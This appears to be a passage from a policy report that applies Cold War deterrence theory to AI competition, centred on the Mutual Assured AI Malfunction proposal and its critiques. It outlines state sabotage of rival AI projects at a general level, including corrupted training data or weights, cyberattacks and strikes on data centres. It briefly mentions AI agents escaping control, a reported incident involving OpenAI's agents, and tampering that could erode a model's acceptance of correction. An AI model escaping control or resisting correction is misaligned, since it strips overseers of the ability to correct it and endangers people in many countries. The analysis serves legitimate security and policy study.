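Better warning systems can also save missiles by allowing them to be launched before an attack lands, but Schelling noted that an uncertain warning still leaves a choice between risking a mistaken war and risking the missiles. Forces that can survive an attack without warning avoid this choice, but they can have more accidents. Keeping armed bombers in the air led to crashes like the one near Thule, yet it also gave commanders less reason to hurry. Schelling therefore distinguished a force prone to accidents from one prone to accidental war.

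### Do secure arsenals encourage smaller wars?

If both sides are sure that nobody will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight at lower levels. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. The South Asia specialist Michael Krepon describes how the superpowers avoided direct war but competed through proxy wars and repeated crises. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) describes a policy dilemma in which measures that make the nuclear relationship between the two countries safer could also make low-level conflict considerably more likely.

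India and Pakistan have kept fighting. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, India responded to terrorism with growing force in three crises between 2016 and 2025, and Pakistan's replies grew stronger in 2019 and 2025. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) says that nuclear deterrence can help contain such violence, but that it could still escalate through misjudgment, passion or faulty technology.

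These crises don't show whether secure arsenals are to blame, because the paradox has two versions. In one, states take risks because they are confident that a small war will stay small. In the other, a weaker state takes risks because the danger of nuclear war keeps the stronger one from hitting back hard. If the second version is right, the problem is the remaining danger of escalation, which less secure arsenals would increase. Even in the first version, vulnerable arsenals would be a bad remedy, since they would discourage small wars only by making each one more likely to become nuclear.

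### Could AI make a disarming strike possible?

An attacker that could destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear forces at once would have little retaliation to fear. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains why such a strike is nearly impossible today. No state knows where all of a rival's submarines and missile launchers are, and no state has missiles fast and precise enough to destroy every silo before the rival launches. The article argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that such research might produce ways to locate submarines and mobile missiles, more precise guidance, and defences against retaliation.

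*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that defences only have to stop the weapons that survive the first strike, so the case is stronger for these technologies together than for any one of them. If a country has 200 warheads, a defence that stops 90% of them would alone let 20 through, and a first strike that destroys 95% would alone leave ten. Against an attacker with both, an average of one warhead would get through.

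That average can mislead. Suppose the 200 warheads are on four submarines with 50 each, and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each submarine. The attacker then has about an 81% chance of destroying all four. In the other 19% of cases, at least one submarine survives, and about five of its 50 warheads get through. The attacker also has to risk its cities on a system it can never test against the real target.

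Some countermeasures need no new technology. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, accepts that drones and fast data analysis could make mobile launchers easier to follow, but notes that an attacker would have to track all of them at once across a large country and hit them before they moved. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could reach anywhere within 30 kilometres of its last known position during a missile's 30-minute flight, so the missile would need updates on the way to locate it.

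Submarines are even harder to find. Underwater drones have little power and can't easily communicate through water. Horowitz thinks an attacker would need a very large number of sensors even to watch British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also concludes that, for now, physics makes submarines very hard to detect.

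An attacker might instead disable the command system, so that the submarines survive but never receive an order. Governments can add communication links or give commanders authority to fire if they lose contact, though the second option weakens protection against unauthorised use. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, consider how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Even if a more automatic threat deterred better, a mistake could still trigger it.

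As a last resort, a threatened state could use torpedoes, stealth bombers or weapons hidden in advance inside the rival's territory. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions more extreme options, such as an engineered bioweapon. These might preserve deterrence, but they would fail badly at Wohlstetter's first hurdle, safe operation in peacetime.

The evidence favours the defenders for now. In an interview published by Rodriguez (2026), the policy specialists Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also conclude that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. But AI might help to invent new sensors and defences that make a disarming strike possible, so the limits of today's sonar only partly answer that concern. Nuclear specialists also don't always follow the latest AI research, according to the 80,000 Hours transcript of the interview. Much depends on whether one side gets far ahead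 in AI. If both sides have similar AI, the defender can use it to hide submarines better while the attacker uses it to search. An attacker would also have to build and deploy its new systems, which gives the defender time to react.

In the worked example, leaders respond to the attack they expect, so fear of a disarming strike could do damage long before one was possible. If they think AI is about to expose their submarines, they may add weapons, put missiles on higher alert or plan to launch on warning.

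### Horowitz on confidence and caution

Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that fear also affects how states themselves use AI. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a surprise attack may accept unreliable automation because it is fast or works without people, while a state confident in its second strike has little to gain from it.

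The danger also changes as a technology matures. Early on, people expect too much of AI and may trust it when it is wrong. After some failures, they may trust it too little and ignore it when it could have identified a false alarm. With experience, their expectations come closer to what it can do. On this account, the risk is highest when a state is insecure and its officers overrate a new technology.

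Horowitz's main evidence is the contrast between the United States and Russia. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions, and the US Air Force chose not to make its new B-21 bomber uncrewed. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon, although experts disagree about whether it exists or how close it is to deployment. Horowitz predicts that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, will find automation more tempting than states with secure forces do. The Soviet Perimeter system also fits the argument, because it was a product of the same insecurity.

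But there are other explanations for the contrast. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest to its weaker conventional forces, which is different from doubting its second strike. He also suggests that autocrats may prefer machines because they distrust their soldiers, which would also explain why Russia is keener than the United States. We can't tell from two countries which explanation matters most. Horowitz admits that there isn't yet enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability, and presents the link with second-strike confidence as a hypothesis to test in the coming years.

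American caution may also be weaker than official promises suggest. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that the United States is modernising its command system and that early warning is already partly automated. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that nuclear states are adopting AI before they have adequate safeguards. This doesn't refute Horowitz, who predicts only that secure states will avoid dangerous uses of AI. If Horowitz is right, a government that uses AI to hunt its rival's submarines gives that rival a reason to automate its own forces, and may then face a less reliable opponent.

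### Is there a second strike in AI competition?

An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point says that Cold War ideas about deterrence can still help people think about AI if used with discernment. For second-strike capability, this means asking what would survive an attack and how the country attacked could then retaliate. It also means defining an attack, since a rival might bomb a country's data centres, sabotage its models, or build much better AI and use the lead to make demands.

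Surviving nuclear forces come closest to clearing all six of Wohlstetter's hurdles. A Lawfare article points out that nuclear weapons rely on old, fairly simple technology and that many American ones are on submarines hidden at sea, so a rival's better software doesn't by itself make them useless. Surviving forces could deter an invasion or a nuclear attack, and probably an ultimatum that threatened a state's existence.

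Nuclear forces could not credibly deter the theft of a model, a cyberattack on a company or a rival's progress in research. Wohlstetter described how threats of massive retaliation for minor provocations lost their force once the Soviets could hit back, and a threat to start a nuclear war over a training run has the same weakness. Nuclear forces also can't deter the accidental escape of an AI agent, since nobody decides to release it. And if AI did make a disarming strike possible, they would no longer protect the weaker state.

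**Dispersed computing power** means spreading AI chips over many sites, so that no single attack destroys them all. This could discourage an attack meant to stop a country from using AI, because the surviving sites could keep running existing models. Training a large new model is harder, however, when the chips are far apart. If the sites depend on the same power grid or software, one attack could also disable many of them.

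Dispersing chips is expensive, because data centres can cost billions of dollars. An attack could cost far less. Wohlstetter estimated that a $16 million missile could destroy an unprotected bomber squadron worth $500 million. Chips that survive an attack also do nothing by themselves to hurt the attacker. Their owner could use them to run AI agents that launch cyberattacks in return, but this is a poor deterrent. A submarine deters because the enemy knows what it can do, whereas a cyberattack depends on a software flaw that the enemy can fix once it is revealed. If the country keeps the flaw secret, the enemy may not believe the threat. The same agents would work at least as well in a surprise attack, before the victim had raised its defences, so they may make a crisis less stable.

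**A stolen or copied model** can easily survive an attack because its weights can fit on a few storage drives in a safe. A country that keeps copies of its own models can recover from an attack that wipes its data centres, provided it still has chips to run them. Stealing a rival's best model also narrows the rival's lead, which might make the rival less confident about using that lead to coerce the country. But Wohlstetter warned against confusing deterrence with matching an enemy's weapons. The stolen copy becomes outdated as the rival trains new models, and the rival knows the copy's weaknesses.

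The holder of a copy could use it to punish an attacker only by publishing it. Threatening to do so would resemble holding a hostage, and Schelling described populations in a balance of terror as hostages. The threat might deter a rival from moderate provocations, because publication would give the rival's other competitors a valuable model and might give criminals a dangerous one. It wouldn't deter a rival that already had a better model. The holder would also suffer from whatever criminals did with the published model, and could carry out the threat only once.

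None of these helps a state much against a rival that peacefully pulls ahead and stays ahead. A state that expects to be unable to respond later has a reason to interfere now, much as a country with vulnerable missiles has a reason to fire early. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on states being willing to sabotage a rival's AI before the rival has won.

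## Deterring a rival's AI project by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed deterrence by sabotage and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which both sides have a second-strike capability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

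### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every cognitive task. If only one state had it, that state could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might find a way to make its rivals' nuclear deterrents ineffective. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build the next generation of AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

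A rival would be in danger however such a project ended. If the developer kept control of its AI, it could dominate the rival, and if it lost control, the AI could threaten everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the rival would disable the project rather than wait, and that a government that foresees this has little reason to start one. They describe five levels of response:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read developers' messages and get into their devices and buildings.
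2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders steal a model's weights, quietly spoil its training or make its chips fail more often.
3. **Overt cyberattacks.** Hackers delete code or attack data centres and the power plants that supply them.
4. **Physical attacks.** The rival strikes the same data centres or power plants with missiles or other weapons.
5. **Broader hostilities.** The rival attacks many data centres at once or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

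They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and say they are describing a form of deterrence rather than advocating attacks. They doubt that a developer could protect itself. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

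*Superintelligence Strategy* is inconsistent about whether this regime already exists. In the abstract, MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position. In the summary, they are approaching it, and in an appendix answer, it may exist soon. The last of these claims is the weakest and the easiest to defend. Data centres are exposed and intelligence agencies can attack them, but deterrence also needs leaders who expect an attack. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think this way so far.

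Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff would need maintenance. Governments would tell each other how they might escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, prepare better cyberattacks so that missiles remain a last resort, and keep AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states. Inspectors would check which sites were developing dangerous new models and which only ran consumer services. AI systems might do some of this checking without revealing company secrets. States would also agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Eventually they would supervise a slow recursion together and share its benefits.

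### Prevention instead of punishment

MAD threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. David Abecassis explains the distinction in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Deterrence by denial persuades opponents that an act will probably fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades them that they would regret it even if it succeeded.

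The difference matters because a failed AI project is a much smaller loss than a nuclear war. Suppose a state values winning the race at 100, having its project sabotaged at −20, and holding back at 0. If *p* is the probability that sabotage succeeds, the expected value of racing is 100(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, so racing is better than holding back unless *p* is at least 100/120, or about 83%. If the loss were 1,000, to represent nuclear retaliation, the threshold would be 100/1,100, or about 9%. A severe enough punishment can therefore deter a state even when it is unlikely to happen, but a threat of denial has to be very likely to succeed.

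The other assumptions matter just as much:

| Case | Value if sabotage succeeds | Value of holding back | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage ends the project | −20 | 0 | above 83% |
| Nuclear-scale punishment | −1,000 | 0 | above 9% |
| Holding back costs as much as sabotage | −20 | −20 | no chance is enough |
| Sabotage leaves a 50% chance of winning later | +30 | 0 | no chance is enough |

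The third case comes from a RAND critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, in which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state that halts its AI development loses essentially what a sabotaged state loses, its programme, so it might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails. In the fourth case, a sabotaged state still has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50, but loses 20 from the attack, leaving it with 30. Racing is then better than halting even if sabotage is certain to succeed.

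These figures probably make deterrence look harder than it is, because they don't account for risk aversion. Abecassis notes that cautious leaders might not gamble a huge investment even if the odds slightly favoured it. But the second case makes punishment look too easy, because a threat of nuclear war over a training run is hardly credible. If leaders put the chance of war at 1%, the threat would not deter them.

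The success of MAD is therefore poor evidence for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja largely agree: they call the parallel a teaching aid, base their case on the features of AI, and say it is unhelpful for critics to judge MAIM by the assumptions behind MAD. Attempts to stop a country from getting the bomb are closer precedents. One is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with at the time, and both leading AI powers have them today.

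### Would a lead be decisive?

The prize may be smaller than 100. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney observed in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI had improved fairly steadily, that China was only about six months behind the United States, and that it could probably steal the best American models. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Discoveries would also take years to become weapons or products, so no single moment would let one state dominate the others.

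Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a short lead in time can become a huge lead in capability once AI does the research. They point out that most leading AI companies are planning for this, and that states can't base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. This is a good reason for a government to watch its rivals closely, but a weaker reason to attack them, because an attacker has to be fairly confident that the danger is real.

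Leaders' beliefs about superintelligence matter more here than whether those beliefs are correct. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This makes a preventive attack less likely, but also makes those policymakers less careful about losing control of their own AI.

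### Can a rival see what is happening?

A state can only sabotage a dangerous project in time if it knows about it. Jason Ross Arnold sets out four difficulties in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025):

- Chips and data centres are visible, but new algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors.
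- A breakthrough could come too fast for anyone to detect it and respond.
- Many laboratories at many sites do the research, which stretches intelligence agencies.
- Spying on a project to judge its progress looks much like stealing its secrets to catch up, so the spying can itself raise tensions.

An agency might therefore see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss a real bid.

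Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They add that under most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond, and that inspections would improve visibility.

They are right that MAIM doesn't cause the uncertainty, but a policy of attacking suspicious projects makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose a rival has 50 large AI projects, one of which is a recursion. Analysts recognise a recursion 90% of the time and wrongly suspect 10% of the other projects. On average, the analysts suspect 0.9 dangerous projects and 4.9 harmless ones, so about five out of six suspicions are wrong. As with missile warnings, most alarms are false because the events they are meant to detect are rare.

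The comparison with missile warnings also supports Hendrycks and Khoja, because a government with months to act can check its first impression against other evidence. Their reply therefore depends most on their estimate of how long a recursion takes. Arnold fears a much faster breakthrough, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which it takes minutes, hours or days. A government could not then check its first impression or carry out most kinds of sabotage in time.

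### Where is the red line?

Even a government that could fully observe a rival's AI project would have to decide when to act. Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence, and the first three concern the red line, the point at which the threatened response begins. The opponent must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. AI development has no event that marks such a line as obviously as a missile launch does.

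Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line a rival must not cross. Abecassis objects that this line comes very late, when a state might be only a short step from a decisive advantage. A state could also approach it by salami slicing, taking small steps that never seem to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think a feedback loop of AI building AI may already be in its early stages, since AI agents now do much of the work. It would be hard to say when "AI-assisted" research became "autonomous". Developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, so they might cross the line without meaning to.

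Inspections would help, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it could detect only through the inspections it is demanding. The state would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres, which begins to look like blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the power grid. Laws also use undefined words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. If all else fails, a state can use mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

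Vague red lines clearly can work, though the power grid is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons not to attack it. Using sabotage to send a message raises the more specific problem of attribution. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could reliably trace AI-related attacks, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that tracing is unnecessary because the risk of sabotage deters regardless of who is behind it. That may be true of the general risk, but a developer whose training run mysteriously goes wrong learns nothing about China's red lines unless it knows that China was responsible and why. Sabotage is therefore less useful as a warning when it is easier to deny.

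Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the building of very large data centres. These are physical and easier to count, so this line comes much closer than one around autonomous research to meeting the condition that made nuclear inspection work. Abecassis acknowledges that states would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Would sabotage delay enough and stay limited?

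Sabotage has to set a project back substantially without starting a war. Abecassis doubts that it would cause such a setback, because developers watch training closely and keep saved copies, so they can return to the last good version. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges within its reach. In war games about superintelligence that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other. This slowed both programmes, but no attack ever halted AI development, though Abecassis admits the sample is small.

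Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stay limited. The 2018 American nuclear strategy suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, so this threat could deter them from sabotage. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

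Hendrycks and Khoja respond that AI development is unusually fragile because it depends on expensive hardware in a few enormous buildings, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also deny that MAIM has to stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and effort on protection instead of research. If it protected itself and refused to negotiate, it would also reveal its intentions and give other states better grounds for stronger measures.

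Whether a delay is long enough depends on its purpose. If one state leads by six months and sabotage delays it by six months, it loses its lead, which may be enough to prevent a monopoly. The delay does much less to prevent a loss of control, because both states still reach the dangerous stage. Once the second state is level or ahead, it becomes a target too, which is roughly what happened in the war games.

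The attacks least likely to start a war, such as tampering with training data, are also the easiest to recover from. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that nuclear explosions high above the United States could damage enough electronics to set AI back by years. Nobody would regard such an attack as limited. Blocking chip supplies may be the best compromise, since it is slow and visible but doesn't destroy anything on the rival's territory. Once the public has downloaded a model's weights, no attack can remove it from circulation.

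### Is the arrangement an equilibrium?

In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing course alone. In the first worked case, suppose that sabotage succeeds 90% of the time. Racing is then worth 10 − 18 = −8, so both states hold back. If one of them can secretly spend 10 on protecting its project, and this lowers the chance of successful sabotage to 60%, racing is worth 40 − 12 − 10 = 18 to that state, and mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

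This is why Hendrycks and colleagues want states not to fortify their data centres. The nuclear balance depends on each side's retaliatory weapons surviving an attack, whereas MAIM depends on each side's AI projects staying vulnerable. This is difficult to arrange because they also want companies to protect their models from terrorists. They recommend security that would stop a well-funded terrorist group but not the top operations of the most capable states. Delaney lists avoiding the highest level of security as one policy for people who prefer MAIM to an American race. A company would struggle to explain to its customers or its own government why it had chosen to stay vulnerable to Chinese intelligence.

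Rehman and colleagues also argue that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack, and so escape the threat. Each side would therefore watch the other with near paranoia, producing what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes a version of Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if better surveillance and security made covert sabotage impossible, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

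Hendrycks and Khoja say critics are mostly objecting to the race itself. They think powerful states will consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends, so agreed levels of response, inspections and regular talks are better than unplanned attacks. A state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose war if it lost hope of stopping or copying its rivals by milder means. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint more reliably.

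This reply depends on whether states would attack anyway. Rules for limited sabotage could prevent something worse if they would, but openly planning sabotage could create the danger it is meant to control if they wouldn't. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. But they think either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

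Delaney estimates the probability of each step, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China threatens. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down in response. The chance that all three happen is about 25%. These figures are personal judgments, and Delaney notes that they affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. The argument is plausible, but its three uncertain steps make the conclusion unlikely, although a 25% chance is still too high to ignore.

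### RAND's alternative

In 2026, researchers at RAND proposed nearly the opposite policy. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to disperse, conceal and harden them so that an attack would achieve little. Each country would also protect its infrastructure, keep up in AI and retain many ways to retaliate. Mazarr argues that this is closer to the real logic of the Cold War, which kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.)

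The two sides disagree about fortified data centres because they expect superintelligence to arrive in different ways. If it comes gradually, as Mazarr expects, vulnerable projects invite attacks for little benefit, and resilience is the better policy. If it comes suddenly and gives its owner a decisive advantage, rivals have no way to stop a protected project. Mazarr concedes that frightened leaders might act on the second view even if the first is correct.

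Resilience by itself also doesn't reduce the danger from careless developers. Frelinger and Mueller say they don't aim to restrict the pace of AI progress. A well-protected laboratory can still lose control of its AI, and it is harder for outsiders to stop than an exposed one.

### Slower, or more secretive and hasty?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM would reduce accidents by postponing superintelligence. They note that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They warn that officials who fear losing an AI race might accept a chance of catastrophe above 10%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that deterrence has an advantage here, because mutual threats slow both sides down while a race speeds them up. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose aiming the threats at the riskiest methods, especially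 autonomous AI research, to give developers a reason to choose safer ones.

A threat that grows with time can have the opposite effect. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of sabotaging a project each month it runs. A careful project takes 24 months, and a hasty one that skips safety work takes 12. The careful project has a 92% chance of being sabotaged, which is above the 83% threshold, so it isn't worth starting. The hasty one is still worth starting because its chance of being sabotaged is only 72%.

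Hiding a project also makes it harder to sabotage, but it leaves fewer outside experts to notice mistakes and less chance to learn from other developers' accidents. After the Hugging Face attack, METR's investigators could examine what OpenAI's agents had done because the company gave them access. A government hiding a project from foreign spies would be much less likely to give outsiders such access.

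Sabotage could cause an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest corrupting a model's data or weights so that it performs poorly, and note that training is unpredictable enough to hide the damage. But the tampering might instead damage what the model has learned about accepting correction, and its developers might release it without knowing. An ordinary bug could also look like sabotage to a nervous government, which might then retaliate.

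Projects have more incentive to be careful and open if accepting inspection makes sabotage less likely. Suppose the monthly chance of sabotage falls to 1% for projects that accept inspection. The careful project's total risk then drops to about 21%, and being careful and open is worth far more than being hasty. But rivals would have to leave inspected projects alone, and under the argument for MAIM they have a reason not to, because a safe project that succeeds under its owner's control could still let that owner dominate everyone else. A rival would probably leave the project alone only if it expected a share of the benefits or a say in how the project was run.

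## Sharing safety technology with an adversary

A government can help a rival run its project more safely instead of sabotaging it. The motive is self-interest, because an accident in one country can harm another. A missile launched by a Soviet officer without orders would have done as much damage to an American city as one launched on orders from Moscow. In the early 1960s, when crises over Berlin and Cuba brought the two countries close to war, American officials therefore told the Soviet Union about permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on American nuclear weapons.

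People who want the United States to help China make its AI safer often cite this precedent. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) examined it in *Keep your enemies safer*, along with later cases in which the United States considered giving similar help and sometimes refused.

### What the helper gains

Suppose a rival's arsenal has a 1% chance each year of an unauthorised launch at another country's territory, and that country could halve the chance by sharing a better lock. It would avoid a 0.5% yearly chance of losing a city and give up only the lock's design. A country can benefit from sharing without any goodwill towards the rival, but only if the rival's accidents would hurt it, the rival would actually use the device, and the device would add little to the harm the rival could do on purpose. A lock adds little because it doesn't make a missile fly farther or hit harder.

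Only some AI accidents in a rival country would also do serious harm abroad. An escaped agent can break into computers in any country, but a faulty model that delays trains in Shanghai does little harm outside China. The case for sharing safety technology with a rival is therefore strongest for agents that can act across borders and for models that could help terrorists make a weapon.

### Objections to helping

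Some people worry that safety assistance rewards proliferation. If a country tests a bomb and then receives help securing it, other governments may expect the same treatment. But locks and guard training are worth far less than a nuclear programme costs, so they are unlikely to decide whether a government builds a bomb. The objection is stronger if the help also amounts to recognition as a legitimate nuclear power, which some governments want very much. The objection doesn't apply to an established rival. The Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for over a decade when it heard about PALs, and China already has advanced AI.

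A more serious worry is that a rival given safety technology will take more risks, as a driver with a seatbelt might drive faster. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that American officials feared better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, raising the total risk.

Whether the total risk rises depends on how much the device reduces the risk from each weapon and how many more weapons the rival puts on alert. If a lock halves the risk from each weapon on alert, the rival cancels the benefit by putting twice as many on alert. If the lock cuts the risk by 90%, the rival would need ten times as many. In general, a device that removes a fraction *r* of the risk still helps if the rival multiplies the number of weapons on alert by less than 1/(1 − *r*). This limit is easiest to exceed when a country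 starts with almost no weapons on alert. Pakistan reportedly stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so even a small move towards readiness could have outweighed the benefit of a good lock.

AI developers can increase their exposure to risk much faster than nuclear states can. Suppose shared safety technology cuts an agent's misbehaviour from one task in 100 to one in 1,000. If its developer then gives it 20 times as many tasks, it misbehaves in twice as many tasks as before. But competition might have pushed the developer to expand anyway, in which case the technology would have prevented nine-tenths of the misbehaviour. Sharing should therefore be judged against what the rival would have done without it, which is usually hard to know.

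Helping can also reveal the helper's own weaknesses. A detailed description of a lock may show an enemy how to defeat it, and a modern lock is so closely integrated with the weapon that it is hard to explain one without the other. But the rival reveals information too. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value AI safety talks partly because Washington can learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities from them. This gives American sceptics a reason to support the talks, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say as little as possible.

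Politicians who approve such help also take a risk at home. Opponents can criticise them for giving American technology to an enemy, and they can't defend themselves by naming an accident it prevented. Exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories ended after the 1999 Cox Report, published by a committee of the US House of Representatives, accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Helping an adversary may still be worthwhile, but political opposition could end a programme before it works, particularly if it depends on years of regular contact.

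The country receiving help also has reason to be cautious, because a safety device from an enemy may contain a back door. In 2007 David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times that Pakistani officials suspected American locks might hide a "kill switch" that could disable their weapons. That fear is reasonable, and it applies to AI too. Given the published arguments for sabotaging a rival's AI, a government would be foolish to install a rival's monitoring software without inspecting it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had a back door, which Nvidia denied.

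The simplest remedy is to share the idea and let the other side build its own version. Ding's theory is largely about when that is possible.

### Ding's theory

Ding argues that whether a state helps an adversary with safety technology depends on the technology itself, as well as on how the state weighs the danger of an accident against the disadvantages of helping. Some safety devices are simple enough that one expert can explain the principle to another in a conversation. Others depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. An engineer may know from years of failed tests which part to suspect when a switch behaves oddly, but be unable to write a manual that would teach this to a stranger.

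Engineers from both countries have to work together to transfer a complex device. The recipients must describe their own weapons in enough detail to get useful advice, and the helpers must answer questions without giving away secrets. Neither side will do this unless it has some confidence in the other's engineers, which usually comes from earlier work together. The theory therefore predicts that rivals can share simple devices with little prior contact, but will share complex ones only if their experts already have working relationships.

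Ding used interviews and archival records to compare four periods in which the United States considered helping another nuclear power.

| Case | Technology | Earlier ties between weapons experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple | Few | The United States shared the idea of PALs |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Few | It withheld the technology |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Very few | It withheld PALs but helped with guarding |
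| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Many | Engineers worked together for years |

**The Soviet Union.** Early PALs were basically combination locks. In December 1962, about six months after Kennedy decided to buy them for the weapons assigned to NATO, the Pentagon official John McNaughton described the idea in a public speech. Drawing on Ding's study, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the United States could share the idea with the Soviets because both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because the locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

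The Soviets could also build their own locks, so they did not have to check American hardware for back doors. They later used locks on their weapons, but it is hard to tell how much the American disclosure contributed. A government with strict control over its officers might have developed locks anyway.

By the 1990s, American safety devices were electronic and built deep into the warhead, so explaining them would have taken far more than a speech. The United States did not share them with China, although RAND judges that circumstances tended to favour sharing with both China and Pakistan. RAND attributes the failure to share partly to a lack of earlier engagement.

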